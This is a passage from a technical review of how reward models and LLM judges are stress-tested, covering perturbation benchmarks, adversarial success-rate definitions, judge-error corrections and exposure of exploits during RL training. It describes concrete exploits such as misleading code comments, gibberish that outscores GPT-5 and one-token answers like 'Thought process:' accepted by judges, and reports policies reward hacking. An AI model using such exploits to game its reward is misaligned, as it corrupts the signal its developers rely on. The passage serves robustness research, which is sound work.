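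Suppose a correct response scores 2.0 and an incorrect one 1.5, and the usual spread of scores is 0.5. After paraphrasing, they score 1.4 and 1.6. On this pair, accuracy drops from 100% to 0%, the flip rate is 100%, and the standardized shifts are −1.2 and +0.2. If paraphrasing had instead lowered both scores by 0.6, the accuracy loss and flip rate would be zero, but both shifts would be −1.2. Training a policy on these scores would still push it strongly toward the original wording.

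Accuracy loss can also hide flips that cancel out. If an edit turns 12 of 100 pairs from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 4 points, although the flip rate is 20%.

### Rewording RewardBench

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to RewardBench pairs and tests ten reward models. Seven of the models output a score, and three pick the better response. Most of the transformations change both responses in the same way. Quotation marks around a response might justify a slightly lower score, but putting them around both should not change which one ranks higher.

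The table shows accuracy before and after seven of the transformations.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | QRM-Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web link added | 92% → 89% | 89% → 88% | 71% → 76% |
| One character replaced in 30% of words | 91% → 85% | 88% → 78% | 75% → 79% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 70B | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 75% → 65% |
| Letters replaced by look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 75% → 55% |
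| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 55% → 53% |
| "# bad" comments in both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 70% → 91% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 70% → 18% |

The misleading comments lowered accuracy the most. GRM-Llama3.2-3B fell from 96% to 10%, far below chance, although the comments don't change what the programs do.

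RewardBench's mathematics pairs have another flaw. The correct solution always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork model lost 22 points, so part of its original accuracy probably came from recognizing the box.

A weak reward model can look robust when robustness is measured by accuracy loss. QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy started at about 70% and often rose after an edit, which counts as a negative loss. Putting the same comment in both programs raised its accuracy from 70% to 91%, so at least 21% of its rankings flipped. Measuring the flip rate would have revealed this instability.

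The scoring model that did best of the seven on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations. This is good evidence that a RewardBench ranking is fragile, but it doesn't establish a better ranking, because an average over the transformations depends heavily on how many extreme transformations it includes.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, by penalizing the squared difference between the two scores. On Chat Hard, the average drop in accuracy over all the transformations shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On the safety pairs, the model became more stable but less accurate. The drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, while accuracy on the edited pairs fell from 75.3% to 73.1%.

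They compared responses selected with this reward model, or written by models trained with it, against the equivalent responses for a normally trained reward model, using Llama 3 70B as the judge. The responses obtained with the stable reward model won up to 59% of comparisons. Among pairs of nearly equal length, they won 58% and 57% under best-of-64 and 52% after fine-tuning on selected responses. Each of these length-matched checks used only 100 to 250 pairs, too few to distinguish 52% from a tie.

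### Style against correctness

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines both halves of the test in one grid. For each of 1,327 prompts, it includes a correct and an incorrect response, each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs. Normal accuracy covers the three pairs with matching styles, easy accuracy covers the three in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect response does.

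| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model that scores only length | about 100 | about 50 | about 0 | about 50 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

A reward model that gave every response the same score would pass a pure invariance test, but it would fail this one because it would average only 50%. However, the average doesn't show the direction of a bias. BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct have nearly the same average, although the first strongly prefers elaborate responses and the second mildly prefers plain ones. Easy accuracy minus hard accuracy is a better measure of style bias. It is 56 points for BTRM-Qwen2-7B and −12 for SOLAR.

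A one-word error can leave a score almost unchanged. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but it still scored 4.47, and a longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

Liu and colleagues tested whether these scores track policy performance, using four reward models and the policies that other researchers had trained against them with PPO. RM-Bench accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with policy results (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The p-values match a sample of 12, as expected from four reward models on three kinds of task, so the points are not independent. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, which may have made the correlation look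 stronger. In other work, scores on restyled responses predicted Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 results well but predicted overoptimization in mathematics poorly.

### Corrupted reasoning that keeps its score

*Reward Under Attack* tests process reward models separately on harmless and damaging edits. The researchers used GPT-4o to make four kinds of each, editing either the solution to a mathematics question or the question itself. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets.

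| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Made wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Made more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
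| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Both models pass the invariance half easily. On the sensitivity half, many fluent but corrupted solutions kept high scores, which *Reward Under Attack* had already reported in its 2025 workshop version. Which model misses which fault is less certain. According to the paper's text, Skywork usually cuts the score by about 0.8 for an unrelated question and Qwen barely changes it, but the average changes in the table are −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen.

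Some of the "damaging" edits may also do little damage. In the published example of a false assumption, the edit adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, and the solution then continues as before. A small drop in score might be reasonable in that case.

Shihab and colleagues found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B much less stable. Adding redundant steps raised its score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. The results probably differ because the studies combined the step scores differently. Shihab and colleagues analyse the average over steps, whereas *Reward Under Attack* uses Qwen's lowest step score. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.70. Adding three redundant steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.80 but leaves the lowest score at 0.3. The same reward model can therefore pass or fail a robustness test depending on how a developer combines its step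 scores.

Scores can also become less informative when their average changes little. Adding redundant steps slightly lowered the average score from another model, Math-Shepherd-7B, but cut the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.38 to 0.25. Neutral filler text cut the correlation by only 0.01, so added length alone does not explain the drop.

### A statistical test for lost confidence

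An accuracy loss measured on a few hundred pairs may be due to chance. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, replaced this single estimate with a test of whether an edit systematically lowers the reward model's confidence. Confidence here is the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins. In the paraphrased pair above, the margin goes from 0.5 to −0.2, so confidence falls from 0.62 to 0.45, a loss of 0.17. For each kind of edit, they compute the loss on every pair, and then

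effect size = average loss / standard deviation of the losses.

To test whether chance could explain the result, they randomly flip the signs of the losses. If the edit had no systematic effect, a loss would be as likely as an equally large gain, so the flipped data would look like the real data. They repeat this B times and count how many repeats, c, give a test statistic (the effect size times the square root of the number of pairs) at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1), so 4 such repeats out of 999 would give p = 0.005.

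A reward model fails only if the p-value is below the chosen significance level and the effect size is above a user-set tolerance, m. The tolerance matters because with 10,000 pairs even an effect size of 0.02 would be statistically significant. However, the significance test checks only whether the true loss is above zero, not whether it is above m. With 129 pairs, the number of chat prompts in RM-Bench, the effect size has a standard error of about 0.09, so if the measured effect size is close to m, the verdict could easily change with a new sample.

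Zang and colleagues tested ten kinds of edit. Five change the prompt, for example with typos or a random username, and five change the responses, for example with synonyms, Markdown or a translation. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would fail a flawless reward model at least once 40% of the time. They therefore adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. For L tests at level α, the standard procedure finds the largest k for which at least k of the p-values are no higher than αk/L, and counts those as significant. Their version uses

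threshold = αk / (L × w),

where w is the estimated probability that an edit of this kind does no harm. With α = 0.05, L = 10 and k = 4, the standard threshold is 0.02. If w is 0.4 for edits to responses and 0.8 for edits to prompts, the thresholds become 0.05 and 0.025. The test thus becomes more sensitive where harm is common, provided that the estimates of w are sound.

In an audit of 26 reward models on RM-Bench's chat pairs, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. The translation result is hard to interpret, because a reward model might reasonably give two answers closer scores when both are in a language the user didn't ask for.

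The audit tests only invariance, which is whether scores stay the same under edits that should not affect them. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had significant losses under eight of the ten edits, while tulu-2-dpo-13b had none. Yet the Skywork model has the higher average accuracy on RM-Bench, 70.1% against 63.8%.

### What the correlation of −0.88 measures

Zang and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.881 between a reward model's risk in the audit and the performance of policies trained against it. That would be one of the strongest correlations with policy performance in this literature, but it comes from ten reward models, five chosen for low risk and five for high risk, and leaving out the middle of the range inflates a correlation. If all five high-risk models did worse than all five low-risk ones, and the order within each group were random, the expected correlation would be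 −0.76.

The researchers also applied the same kinds of edit as the audit during policy training. For each reward model, they trained two Llama 3 8B policies with PPO on RM-Bench's chat prompts. One trained normally, while the other received edited prompts and instructions to write in the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses, and the researchers measured performance as the win rate of the policy trained with edits against the normally trained one.

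This win rate measures how much the edits hurt training, not how good either policy is, so a reward model that produced two equally bad policies would get 50% and look robust. The experiment suggests that reward models whose confidence drops under these edits also train worse policies when the same edits are present in training. It doesn't show that the audit can pick the best reward model for an ordinary training run.

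### When the rewrite changes more than the wording

Accuracy loss is meaningful only if the edit preserves the correct ranking of the two responses. If a paraphrasing model erased the difference between the responses in 10% of pairs, even a perfect reward model would have to guess on those pairs, and its accuracy would fall by 5 points. The three reward models in the reWordBench table lost 8 to 16 points under paraphrasing, so this kind of error could account for a substantial part of the loss. Wu and colleagues made only small manual checks of meaning. Shihab and colleagues had three annotators examine 500 edited solutions. They found invalid reasoning in 11.3% of the reordered solutions, 3.6% of those with redundant steps and 1.1% of those with confident words.

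Rewriting models also make changes that nobody requested, such as correcting typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting each text twice and comparing the two rewrites. Suppose a negative film review with typos scores 1.0. GPT-4o makes it positive and also fixes the typos, and the score rises to 1.6. When GPT-4o makes the rewritten review negative again, it scores 1.4, because the typos are still gone. The difference between the two rewrites gives a sentiment effect of 0.2. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would give 0.6, which includes 0.4 from fixing the typos.

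Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature under study. The method could improve RM-Bench. Its Markdown responses are mostly originals, while its plain and concise ones are GPT-4o rewrites, so some of the apparent style effect may come from the rewriting itself.

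### Can the policy write the variation?

If typos in a prompt cause the reward model to make scoring errors, training gets noisier, but the policy can't exploit those errors because it can't change its prompts. Edits to responses matter more if the policy can produce them. It can easily change a response's length, formatting or choice of words, but it will almost never replace Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones.

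The KL penalty gives a rough threshold. Since the optimal policy multiplies the odds of one wording over another by exp(score advantage/β), an unusual wording becomes the more common one if

score advantage > β × log(initial odds against it).

With β = 0.1 and initial odds of 1,000 to 1 against, the wording needs an advantage of 0.69. At a trillion to 1 against, it needs 2.76, and training would probably never sample it. Fixed edits may also miss the wordings that matter most, so *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for paraphrases that reverse a preference.

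The most direct check is to edit what a trained policy writes. *Reward Under Attack* does this with a policy trained against Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B. Training raised the policy's average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on the wording. In the fixed test, rephrasing lowered the score from the 7-billion-parameter version of the reward model by only 0.02. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size, but it suggests that tests on ordinary responses can understate a sensitivity to wording that a policy has learned to exploit.

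Developers can repeat this check during training without a gold signal, since it needs only a rewriting model and a second round of scoring. But it would miss exploits that don't depend on wording. The policy trained against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step and then stop. A paraphrase of that sentence would probably score just as well.

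## How should an adversarial success rate be defined?

An adversarial test searches for responses that fool the reward model, often by training another model to write them, whereas a perturbation test uses edits chosen in advance. Researchers usually report the result as an adversarial success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Published rates for leading reward models are often close to 100%, but studies differ in what they count.

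*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) counts a success when the reward model prefers one response and a judge prefers the other. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) counts a string of gibberish as a success if it scores higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tests language models that give yes-or-no verdicts as rewards, and counts a prompt as a success if any string from a large pool, sometimes over 900, turns a correct "no" into a "yes". All three report some rates near 100%, but because they define success differently, these rates don't show which reward model is easiest to fool.

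In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in attacks on chatbots' safety training. In one published comparison, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But the new attack was scored on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the older one on a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. They also sent one chatbot unmodified requests and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 specialized attacks had reached 88% on the same chatbot, with a different judge.

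### One set of results, three success rates

The table below shows invented results for five prompts with four attempts each. Each attempt's cell gives the proxy reward and then the gold score, both in standard deviations from the average score of the starting policy's ordinary responses to that prompt. The second column gives the proxy reward of a strong model's answer.

| Prompt | Strong answer | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
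|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 / −0.3 | 0.9 / −2.4 | −0.5 / −2.8 | 1.8 / −2.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 / −0.6 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.2 / −0.9 | −0.8 / −2.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.1 / −2.1 | 0.7 / −1.2 | −0.2 / −0.4 | 0.5 / 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.1 / −0.7 | −1.0 / −3.0 | 0.9 / −0.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | −0.6 / −2.2 | 0.2 / −0.1 | 0.6 / 0.4 | −0.3 / −1.1 |

| Definition of success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
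| At least one attempt on the prompt has an above-average proxy reward and a below-average gold score | 5 of 5 prompts | 100% |
| At least one attempt on the prompt has an above-average proxy reward and a gold score below −1.96 | 2 of 5 prompts | 40% |
| The attempt has a higher proxy reward than the strong answer and a gold score below −1.96 | 1 of 20 attempts | 5% |

### What counts as high reward and low quality

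An above-average proxy reward is a weak requirement because about half of ordinary responses meet it. A fixed score, such as 4 out of 5, can't be used to compare reward models with different scales. Requiring a higher reward than a strong model's answer is harder to meet, but the difficulty depends on how the reward model scores that answer.

Setting the threshold at a high percentile of the scores for the starting policy's own responses to the same prompt avoids these problems, and it relates directly to how developers use the scores. For example, a response at the 99th percentile would outscore 63 ordinary responses, and so win a best-of-64 selection, about 53% of the time.

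Low quality can mean slightly worse than another response or plainly bad. Bukharin and colleagues used both meanings. Their standard criterion requires only that the reward model and the gold signal rank two responses in opposite orders. Their strict criterion requires a proxy reward above the starting policy's average and a gold score more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. They describe this gold cutoff as the bottom 5% of responses, but for normally distributed scores it is the bottom 2.5%.

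The standard criterion is close to an ordinary accuracy test. A reward model with 67% pairwise accuracy misranks a third of random pairs, and each of these pairs would meet the criterion without any attack. Bukharin and colleagues introduced the strict criterion because similar responses sometimes met the standard criterion by chance.

### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

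1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, this gives 9.6% for 10 attempts and 39% for 50. The formula is unreliable when p differs between prompts. Suppose one reward model always fails on 20% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the prompt. The attack success rate per attempt is 20% for both. With 49 attempts per prompt, the attack still succeeds on only 20% of prompts against the first model, but on almost 100% against the second.

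In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which made eight attempts on each of 100 prompts, 743 of the 800 gibberish responses (92.9%) succeeded. All eight attempts failed on 6 of the prompts, which would almost never happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. On the other 94 prompts, 98.8% of the responses succeeded.

The attacks that Li and colleagues tested also often succeeded on the same prompts. Against one judge, the most effective string succeeded on 32.7% of prompts, and at least one of the ten most effective succeeded on 61.5%. If all ten had been as effective as the first and their successes had been independent, that figure would have been 98%. The top 70 reached only 71%, but the full pool of 936 reached 99.85%, because less effective strings worked on almost all the remaining prompts.

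It is therefore better to record every attempt than to extrapolate from one. If c of N recorded attempts on a prompt succeed, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k).

If 2 of the N = 8 attempts on a prompt succeed, a random subset of k = 4 attempts has a 79% chance of including at least one success. Averaging this probability over prompts gives the success rate for any k up to N.

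An attacker who must choose one of the k responses without seeing the gold score will do worse than this. Bukharin and colleagues generated four responses per prompt and kept the one on which two reward models disagreed most, so their success rate measures the search and the selection rule together. Without filtering, their strict rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 73%.

### Correcting for ordinary successes and judge errors

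Some ordinary responses count as successes without an attack. Suppose proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 67%. One ordinary response in six would have an above-average proxy reward and a below-average gold score. With four ordinary responses per prompt, 52% of prompts would count as successes under the most lenient definition in the invented example, but only about 0.9% would under the strict per-prompt definition.

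Let a be the success rate with the attack and b the rate for the same number of ordinary responses. If the attack always works on some share of prompts and the rest succeed at the ordinary rate, that share is

adjusted rate = (a − b) / (1 − b).

Li and colleagues tested their strings on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores responses from 1 to 5. The strings scored 4 or higher 80.9% of the time, but the original low-quality responses did so 37.7% of the time, which makes the adjusted rate 69%.

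The judge that decides which responses are bad makes mistakes, as answer checkers do. Its sensitivity is the share of true successes it recognizes, and its specificity is the share of failures it correctly rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

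If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 reports a success rate of 60%, the corrected rate is 71%. Estimating the judge's error rates adds uncertainty. With 500 test cases and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the margin of error grows from about 4 points to 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction does not suit every judge. Its variance grows with the inverse square of sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so it is of little use for a judge that is barely better than chance.

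Each attack and each reward model needs its own estimate of the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more successes on the second. In a published test of two Claude models, one judge gave success rates of 24% and 40%, while another reversed the order with 64% and 36%.

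A rate of zero can also come from a judge that misses most successes. If the judge flags none of 100 responses, the rate at which it flags responses is probably below 3%. But if it catches only one success in five, the true success rate could be as high as 15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for transaction agents, points out that a 0% rate puts no limit on the true rate unless people have measured how often the judge misses successes.

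### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that were near the top of RewardBench at the time. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that scored above average on the target reward model but low on a second one. They called this method Adv-RM and compared it with two others. TextFooler swaps words for synonyms, and ordinary overoptimization trains a policy for three times the optimal duration.

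The table gives success rates under the standard criterion. Four people judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each response. The language models judged 128 pairs and had to prefer the same response in both orders.

| Target | Method | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| | Overoptimization | 20% | 32% | 14% |
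| | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| | Overoptimization | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| | Overoptimization | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Adv-RM had the highest success rate under every judge, so the finding that all three reward models have exploitable flaws is well supported. The exact rates are much less certain. With Llama 405B as the judge, attacks succeeded far less often against the 70-billion-parameter model than against the 340-billion-parameter one, but with human judges the rates were similar. If the human judges are right and Llama 405B had no false positives, it detected only about 29% of the successes against the 70-billion-parameter model. The exploits may have worked on Llama 405B too, as Bukharin and colleagues suggest.

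The severity of the flaws also varied. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter model rewarded gibberish inside long answers. The 340-billion-parameter model gave high scores to text without punctuation, which may be only slightly worse than the same text with punctuation. A stricter definition of low quality could therefore change the three rates by different amounts.

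They used the strict criterion only in a synthetic test, with an 8-billion-parameter proxy and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the gold signal. On 128 test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time under both criteria. TextFooler's success rate fell from 18.8% to zero under the strict criterion, and overoptimization's fell from 7.6% to 1.3%.

Comparing TextFooler and Adv-RM by number of attempts alone would leave out most of the computation Adv-RM used. TextFooler made 50 to 100 attempts per response, while Adv-RM made only four per prompt but first trained for about 190 A100 hours.

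### Do attacks transfer between reward models?

Attacks on one reward model sometimes work on another, so a developer might be able to reuse known exploits as a quick test. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models, but their method made some of this likely. When they attacked the Skywork model and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, they used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron as the second reward model. The search therefore favoured responses that the 70-billion-parameter model scored low, which were unlikely to fool it.

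Other searches have found more transfer. The strings that Li and colleagues used against the 70-billion-parameter reward model came from a search on a 3-billion-parameter model, although both belong to the Llama family. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write instructions that help a second model earn higher scores from a judge. The average score for one second model rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10, and the method also raised scores from judges not used in training. The resulting text was fluent, and people rarely flagged it as suspicious. However, a higher score counts as an adversarial success only if the answers did not improve correspondingly.

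A transferred attack that works is evidence of a flaw, but one that fails may not suit the new target. For example, Li and colleagues' strings fooled a judge called general-verifier on less than 4% of prompts in each of four datasets, but a different kind of attack, designed for the judge's input format, succeeded on 32 of 100 mathematics prompts.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with GRPO to earn high scores from a reward model, but scrambled its output before scoring. A fixed rule replaced each token with another, which turned readable text into gibberish. They tried two such rules on two reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens for each of 100 test prompts.

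| Reward model | GPT-5's average score | Random tokens | Gibberish, first rule | Gibberish, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | −3.4 (0% success) | 33.6 (97.6%) | 43.8 (100%) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | −7.9 (1.0%) | 16.9 (97.9%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

The low scores for random tokens show that these reward models don't reward gibberish in general. Scrambling was not enough either, since only 1.1% of responses succeeded under the second rule against the Llama-based model before training. The search had to find particular patterns, many of which repeated fragments of code and words from several languages. No one rated the responses' quality, but the published examples are so incoherent that the lack of ratings hardly matters.

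This is strong evidence that the two reward models lack adversarial resistance, but weak evidence about ordinary training. The researchers used no KL penalty, and the scrambling made it easy for the model to produce text that a normal policy would almost never write. If a normal policy found each token about as surprising as a random pick from 150 options, a 2,048-token response would have a log-probability of about −10,000 nats. At β = 0.1, the response would need a score advantage of about 1,000 points to meet the threshold given earlier for unusual wordings, but the gibberish beat GPT-5's answers by only 26 points.

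Moving gradually toward such text might not raise the score either. When the researchers cut the first rule's responses to 1,792 tokens, the Llama-based model's average score was only about 7, and it jumped above 30 only at the full length. The flaw is a more immediate concern when outsiders can submit text, for example if a developer uses the reward model to filter data from untrusted sources.

A success rate meant to indicate training risk should count only text that the policy might write. Li and colleagues searched among likely continuations and found strings with a perplexity of 1 to 100, so each token was about as predictable as a random pick from that many equally likely options. For gradient-based attacks, they cite perplexities of a million or more. But they measured perplexity with the model used for the search, and the same strings may be unlikely under another policy. When they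 trained a small policy against Omni-Judge, one of the vulnerable judges, the policy never produced the strings that fooled that judge.

They also show that the success rate depends heavily on what the attack is allowed to change. When a string replaced the whole response, the success rate was above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. When they added the string to an incorrect solution, the average success rate was 58% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for a small Llama judge and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

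### Why a low rate may mean little

A high success rate proves that exploits exist, but a low one may only mean that the search was weak. *Reward Under Attack* used the gradients of process reward models to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight new solutions, the tokens raised the average score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B from 0.31 to 0.92. The same method lowered the average from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 0.29 to 0.25, which made the Qwen model look resistant. Yet GRPO training, which uses only the scores, raised the reward from that model to 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero.

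This is likely because the gradient search could only add tokens to a flawed solution. The Qwen model's overall score is its lowest step score, so one bad step kept the score low. The policy avoided this with the one-sentence responses described earlier, which contain no step that could be wrong. The restriction on what the search could change mattered more than its access to gradients.

In this case, the solutions used for the search scored 0.66 without any added tokens, but the best result with 100 tokens was 0.44. The search failed as an optimizer because it couldn't match its starting point, so its low success rate is little evidence of robustness. Testing the same search on a reward model with a known flaw would also reveal this kind of failure.

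The same caution applies when a developer fixes the exploits a search has found. Bukharin and colleagues added their adversarial responses to the reward model's training data and repeated the attack. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, which shows resistance to that attack but not to others. Policies could also train against the repaired reward models for two to three times as many steps before the policies' quality declined, which is better evidence of robustness.

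### What to report

A success rate needs at least the following details:

- The thresholds for high reward and low quality, and whether the rate counts prompts or attempts.
- The search budget, including the number of attempts per prompt, the number of responses scored during the search and the computing time spent training the attacker.
- The attacker's access to the reward model, such as gradients, scores only, or neither if the attack was transferred.
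- The constraints on the text, including its length, which parts the attack could change and how likely the text is under the policy of interest.
- The judge, with its sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled examples from the same attack.
- The success rate of the same number of ordinary responses.
- A 95% interval, calculated by treating prompts as the independent units.

A success rate needs a confidence interval even when it is 100%. Bukharin and colleagues give a standard error of zero for several rates of 100%, but 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate as low as 93%. Responses to the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together, so the interval should be wider than if they were independent. For the 743 successes out of 800, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points if all responses are treated as independent, and about 5 if only the 100 prompts are.

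Most of this fits into a short statement: "The search scored 64 responses per prompt without access to gradients. For 31% of the 500 prompts (95% interval 27–35%), it found a fluent response that scored above the 99th percentile of proxy reward but that human judges rated as bad. For 4% of the prompts, a set of 64 ordinary responses included such a response."

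## Which flaws will a policy find during training?

An adversarial search can produce a long list of flaws in a reward model without showing which ones a policy will exploit. Training reinforces only the responses that the policy writes. Rajan tested graders for scientific tasks by corrupting the outputs of correct solutions, for example by rescaling them or shuffling their rows. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. Yet when Rajan told an AI agent to attack the graders, its attacks failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five whose graders had accepted wrong outputs.

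### Judges that accept empty answers

The most direct evidence on which flaws a policy finds comes from mathematics problems graded by language models. The judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and returns yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. The judge can recognize correct answers in forms that a program would miss, but it may also accept answers with no content.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed for this reason. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking as correct. In later tests on five question sets, this judge accepted "Thought process:" as the whole answer 67% to 91% of the time. Its accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark for such judges, was 94.3%, so an ordinary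 accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

The false-positive rate depends on the prompt as well as the judge. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, the average rate for ten empty answers on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used a prompt that left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. With this prompt, the same model accepted at most 1.3% of the answers in each of six groups of exploits.

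Huang and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can be worse for training. They fine-tuned a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to judge answers. This raised its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 49% to 62% and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 68% to 73%. A policy trained with the original model showed no sign of exploiting it. With the fine-tuned judge, the policy's reward jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to write a single symbol, such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish.

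Tests of the judges alone would not have predicted this. The original judge accepted 23.6% of empty symbols and the fine-tuned judge 29.5%, a small difference. The original judge accepted 20.8% of gibberish and the fine-tuned judge only 10.6%, yet the policy learned to write gibberish for the fine-tuned judge.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that the first flaw a policy exploits depends on two rates. One is the policy's propensity, the share of its responses that follow a given pattern before training. The other is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Their product, multiplied by the number of responses per training step, is the pattern's exposure:

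exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

This is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. The table shows two patterns from one of their runs, which used 256 responses per step.

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority: "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
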